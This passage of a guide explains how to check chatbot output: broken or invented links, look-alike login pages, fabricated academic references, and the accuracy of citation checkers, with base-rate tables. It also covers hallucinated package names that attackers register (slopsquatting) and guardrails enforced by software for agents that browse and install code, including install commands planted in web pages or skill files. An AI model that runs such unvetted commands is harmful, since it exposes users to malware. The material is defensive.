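2. Search the page for the most specific detail in the claim, such as a number or a name, and read the text around it. On the noise agency's page, a search for "80" finds the right number of decibels, but the sentence around it gives a distance of 15 metres, not the user's ear.
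3. If the link fails, search the web for the page's title, or for the site's name with a few words from the claim. This would find Port Ellery's ordinance under `bylaws`.
4. If the search fails too, look up the address in the Wayback Machine and open the saved copy, which may turn out to be an error page. The urlhealth tool automates the lookup but not the reading.
5. Save a copy of any page that matters and note the date. The Wayback Machine can save pages on request, but some publishers block it, so a PDF is a useful backup.

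An archived copy shows what the page contained on one date, which may be enough for a historical claim but not for a current price or rule. If there is no copy, the page may still have existed, but the claim needs another source. To find one, it is better to search for the question ("how loud are petrol leaf blowers?") than for the chatbot's sentence, because searching for the sentence favours pages that agree with it.

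### Login and payment pages

On a page that asks for a password or card number, the first thing to check is who owns the site. A good copy of a bank's site passes every other check, and the padlock in the browser shows only that the connection is encrypted, not who runs the site.

The safest course is to ignore the link and reach the organisation without relying on the answer, such as through the address on a bank card, a number on an old statement or an app already on the phone. Asking the chatbot again is not an independent check, because models tend to repeat the names they invent. A web search is not fully independent either, since scam sites appear in search results.

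A contractor who wants an exemption from Port Ellery's ban could type the city's address from an official letter and follow the city's own links to the permit page. If those links lead to `portellery-permits.example`, the city uses that domain. Many organisations use outside companies to take payments, so an unfamiliar domain isn't always a fraud. A domain registered last month is a reason to stop, but an old one may still be hostile. Security companies monitor new domains, but their warnings may come too late for the first visitors.

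### Papers and other references

A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent code for a publication. Anyone can enter it on the DOI system's website, which redirects to the page where the publication is kept. The check has four steps:

1. Enter the DOI and see what opens.
2. Compare the title, every author, the year and the journal with the reference.
3. Confirm that the journal exists and lists the article.
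4. Read the part of the paper that should support the claim. An abstract is rarely enough for a specific number.

Checking only whether a DOI opens would miss most invented references that have one. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health and checked all 176 references by hand. They judged 35 to be invented. Of these, 33 had a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs opened a real but unrelated article.

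A wrong DOI doesn't prove that a reference is invented. Of the 135 real references with a DOI, 51 had the wrong one. If an examiner had rejected every reference whose DOI didn't lead to the cited paper, 51 of the 84 rejected references (61 percent) would have been real.

Two references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, show how to tell the two cases apart. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, lists both. GPTZero sells software for detecting AI-written text and invented references. Each reference gives an arXiv number, which also forms part of a DOI.

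| Check | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", by Alex Wang and four others | "Webvoyager", by John Doe and Jane Smith |
|---|---|---|
| Does the identifier open a paper? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it the paper cited? | No | No |
| Does a search find the title? | No | Yes, with other authors |
| Conclusion | No such paper | A real paper with the wrong authors and number |

The identifier fails the same way in both cases, and only the title search distinguishes them. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, uses the term "identifier hijacking" for a real identifier attached to the wrong paper. Ansari counted it as the main fault in 4 of GPTZero's 100 examples and a secondary fault in 29 more, though one person classified all the examples.

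Every author's name is worth comparing, because an invented reference can carry the right identifier. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, found 13 fabricated references in 50 survey papers on language models. Nine of them combined the subject of a real work with invented authors and an altered title or venue, and two of those nine had the real work's arXiv number. Software that compared author names flagged only two of the nine.

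A fabricated paper can also pass the first two steps. *The Ghost Couple* (2026) describes papers with invented authors and nonexistent journals on Zenodo, an open repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Zenodo issues a working DOI for each upload, so the DOI opens a page with the expected title and authors. A DOI that starts with 10.5281/zenodo comes from the repository and not from a journal. Many genuine papers and datasets have such DOIs too, so it is more useful to check whether the journal exists and has published the article.

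### When a reference can't be found

The longer searches in the literature end with a check of the journal itself. Linardon and colleagues tried Google Scholar first, then searched by author and by full title, and then tried other databases such as PubMed and WorldCat. Finally, they looked through the journal volume and issue where the article should have been.

In *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction*, Arandjelović (2026) used a similar order to check the references in a commentary on drugs in sport. For each reference that Arandjelović called invented, a Google search for the exact title found only the commentary itself. Finally, Arandjelović looked up the volume and page numbers on the journal's website, where the content never matched the reference.

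Finding a different article at the cited pages is much stronger evidence that a reference is fabricated than an empty search. A database may lack a real paper, but two articles can't normally occupy the same pages of the same issue. The reference might still be to a real article with the wrong volume, so the title search should come first.

Several research teams avoid treating a failed lookup as an invention:

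- *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, an audit of orthodontic advice from five models, separates references that no database returned from those for which the request itself failed. In a manual check of 143 DOIs, the researchers recorded one as absent only if two services both returned a definite 404.
- *MagTrace* (2026) looks up the identifier and the title separately. It left 41 of 589 citations unscored because the nearest title was too similar to reject and too different to accept.
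- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches fail and some of its details are demonstrably false. Missing details don't count.

### How well automated checkers work

A reference checker can miss an invented reference or flag a real one. Developers tend to emphasise the first error. Ali and Elawady, for example, planted 10 non-existent references among 100 and asked two chatbots to check the list. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9, but they don't report how many of the 80 unaltered references either chatbot flagged.

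*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for a system in which several AI agents extract each reference, search the web and compare the details. The system correctly classified 96.6 percent of references in a test set with artificial errors and 94.9 percent in a set with real hallucinations from scholarly papers.

Accuracy overstates how well the system performed, because only 467 of the 3,356 references in the second set were hallucinated. A program that never flagged anything would have been 86 percent accurate. The system caught 444 of the 467 but also flagged 149 real references, so a quarter of its flags were wrong.

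The rival tools' scores differed between the two test sets, although Shi and colleagues argue that the sets gave consistent results. GPT-5.2 flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the artificial set but 1,379 of the 2,889 real references in the other set. A good result on artificial errors is therefore weak evidence of how well a tool checks real reference lists.

*CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026) presents a free tool that looks up each reference in Crossref, the main register of DOIs for journal articles, and in two other databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. The paper explains the method but doesn't report error rates. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested this tool and four others on 104 hand-checked references. CheckIfExist caught 31 of the 33 problem references but also flagged 34 of the 71 good ones.

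The tool's published method may partly explain why the tool raises so many false alarms. If the first match is imperfect, the tool compares the author lists from all three databases and marks any name that isn't in all of them as a "potential fabricated author". If one database lacks the paper, the tool marks every real author this way.

Language models with database access seem to make a similar mistake. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on about 2,500 computer science references, more than half of them deliberately wrong. When GPT-5.1 could search three databases, it caught 97 percent of the wrong references but also flagged 48 percent of the correct ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match.

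The last column of the table shows the share of flagged references that would actually be bad if 2 percent of all references were bad, the rate that Kim, Brendel and Reizinger consider realistic for conference submissions.

| Checker | Tested by | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Flags that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | Its developers | 95% | 5% | 27% |
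| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no search | HALLMARK | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | HALLMARK | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| DOI lookup alone | HALLMARK | 22% | 4% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 with three databases | HALLMARK | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| CheckIfExist | Badalova and Mayr | 94% | 48% | 4% |
| RefChecker | Badalova and Mayr | 97% | 51% | 4% |
| HalRef | Badalova and Mayr | 73% | 75% | 2% |

HalRef flagged good references slightly more often than bad ones, so its flags did not help identify bad references in this test. But Badalova and Mayr's set was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. HalRef is also designed for papers in one conference's format.

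These rates can change without notice. When the HALLMARK team repeated its test of Claude Opus 4.7 four months later, the share of good references the model flagged had risen from 7 to 15 percent. Rewording the prompt changed this share by 10 to 37 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-5.1, without database access, flagged 41 percent of good references from 2021 to 2023 and 76 percent of those from 2024 and 2025, many of which it couldn't have seen in training.

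The best HALLMARK result came from a two-step method in which a rule-based program handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to a language model that could search. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this caught 99 percent of bad references and flagged 4 percent of good ones. The team developed the rule-based program alongside the test and calls the result an upper bound. Even so, if 2 percent of references were bad, only about a third of the flags would be right.

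HALLMARK and CiteAudit both count a real paper cited with the wrong authors or venue as a hallucination. An author who miscopied a conference name could get the same flag as one who cited a paper that doesn't exist.

### Why a flag is not proof

Let *p* be the share of references that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones that a checker catches, and *f* the share of good ones that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are right is

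*p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

With CiteAudit's rates on real papers (*d* = 95.1 percent and *f* = 5.2 percent), 10,000 references would give these results:

| Where the references come from | Share that are bad | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's memory, by Naser's looser count | 17% | 1,616 | 428 | 79% |
| Conference submissions, by HALLMARK's estimate | 2% | 190 | 505 | 27% |
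| Survey papers, by İlter's count | 0.14% | 13 | 515 | 2.5% |

The checker is equally good in all three rows, but when bad references are rare, even a small error rate on the good ones produces more false flags than correct ones. A flag on a list straight from a chatbot is probably right, while the same flag in a published survey is almost certainly wrong. Agreement between several models can help sort a chatbot's suggestions, but it can't confirm that a paper exists.

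In the first version of the study, İlter reported that 17 percent of the citations in the 50 surveys could not be resolved, and took this as a sign of widespread hallucination. İlter then reread the references from the papers' source files instead of their PDFs and searched again for every doubtful one. None of the 939 citations that İlter had first called phantoms was fabricated.

Most of the errors came from how the software read the PDFs. It attached stray text to the ends of valid DOIs, which made them fail, and it extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the first audit's 939 flags was right, so it also missed all 13 references that İlter later found to be fabricated.

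Even careful checkers can flag a real reference as hallucinated. Naser had a second model search the web for 75 references that the audit's software had classed as hallucinated, and it found 8 of them. Anyone checking a flagged reference should therefore start from the reference as the author printed it, in case the software misread it, and then follow the manual search order. If that fails, the fair next step is to ask the author for a copy of the paper.

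### Software packages

A package name needs an ownership check even more than a web page does, because the package manager will download whatever is registered under that name. The best place to get the name is the project's own documentation, not the chatbot's answer. Documentation can be wrong too, as Eriksen found with the database tool, so a few details on the registry page are worth a look:

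- **Publisher.** The account should belong to the project's developers.
- **Source repository.** Anyone can link a package to a famous repository. The link counts for more in the other direction, if the repository's own instructions name the package.
- **Age.** If the first release came after the model suggested the name, the model invented it.
- **History.** A long record of releases is reassuring. A single recent release is a reason to ask why the package exists.

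A patient attacker can fake some of these details, so organisations that install a lot of software shouldn't rely on each programmer to spot a bad package. They can also limit the damage from a mistake.

| Safeguard | How it helps | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Blocks every name that nobody has reviewed | A harmful update to an approved package |
| Pinned versions with checksums | Installs exactly the files that the team tested | A bad choice the first time |
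| Waiting period for new releases | Gives others time to find malware | Malware that nobody reports in time |
| Isolated installation without passwords or keys | Limits what hostile code can steal | Code that runs later, in the finished product |

An approved list is the strongest of these measures against invented names, because it works whether or not an attacker has registered the name, but someone has to review each request. Pinning alone does little against slopsquatting, since it would reinstall the attacker's package if that was the one pinned. A waiting period takes little effort, but a determined attacker can register a name and wait until the period ends.

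### Agents that open links and install software

An agent needs the same checks, but software outside the model should enforce them, because a written instruction is not a dependable barrier, as Yelp found with its chatbot. The evidence on invented links and names supports rules like these:

- The agent may open an address that the user supplied or a search returned, but not one that the model wrote from memory.
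- The software checks the domain again after every redirect.
- The agent may enter passwords or payment details only on domains that a person has put on a fixed list.
- The agent must search for a project's full name, including its owner, before it downloads anything. In the Cursor experiment, runs without a search nearly always got the address wrong.
- An install command on a web page or in a skill file gets the same review as one that the model wrote, since invented names such as react-codeshift can spread that way.
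- A person approves each package that is not on the approved list.

The first rule keeps out invented addresses but not scam sites that a search returns, so passwords and payments need a separate, stricter list. A person asked to approve an action needs enough information on the screen to judge it. A request to run an install command for `portellery-maps` gives the user little to judge by, but adding "first published nine days ago by an account with no other packages" gives a clear reason to refuse. If an agent asks for approval dozens of times a day, many users will probably stop reading the requests, so a good approved list also helps by reducing how often the agent has to ask.
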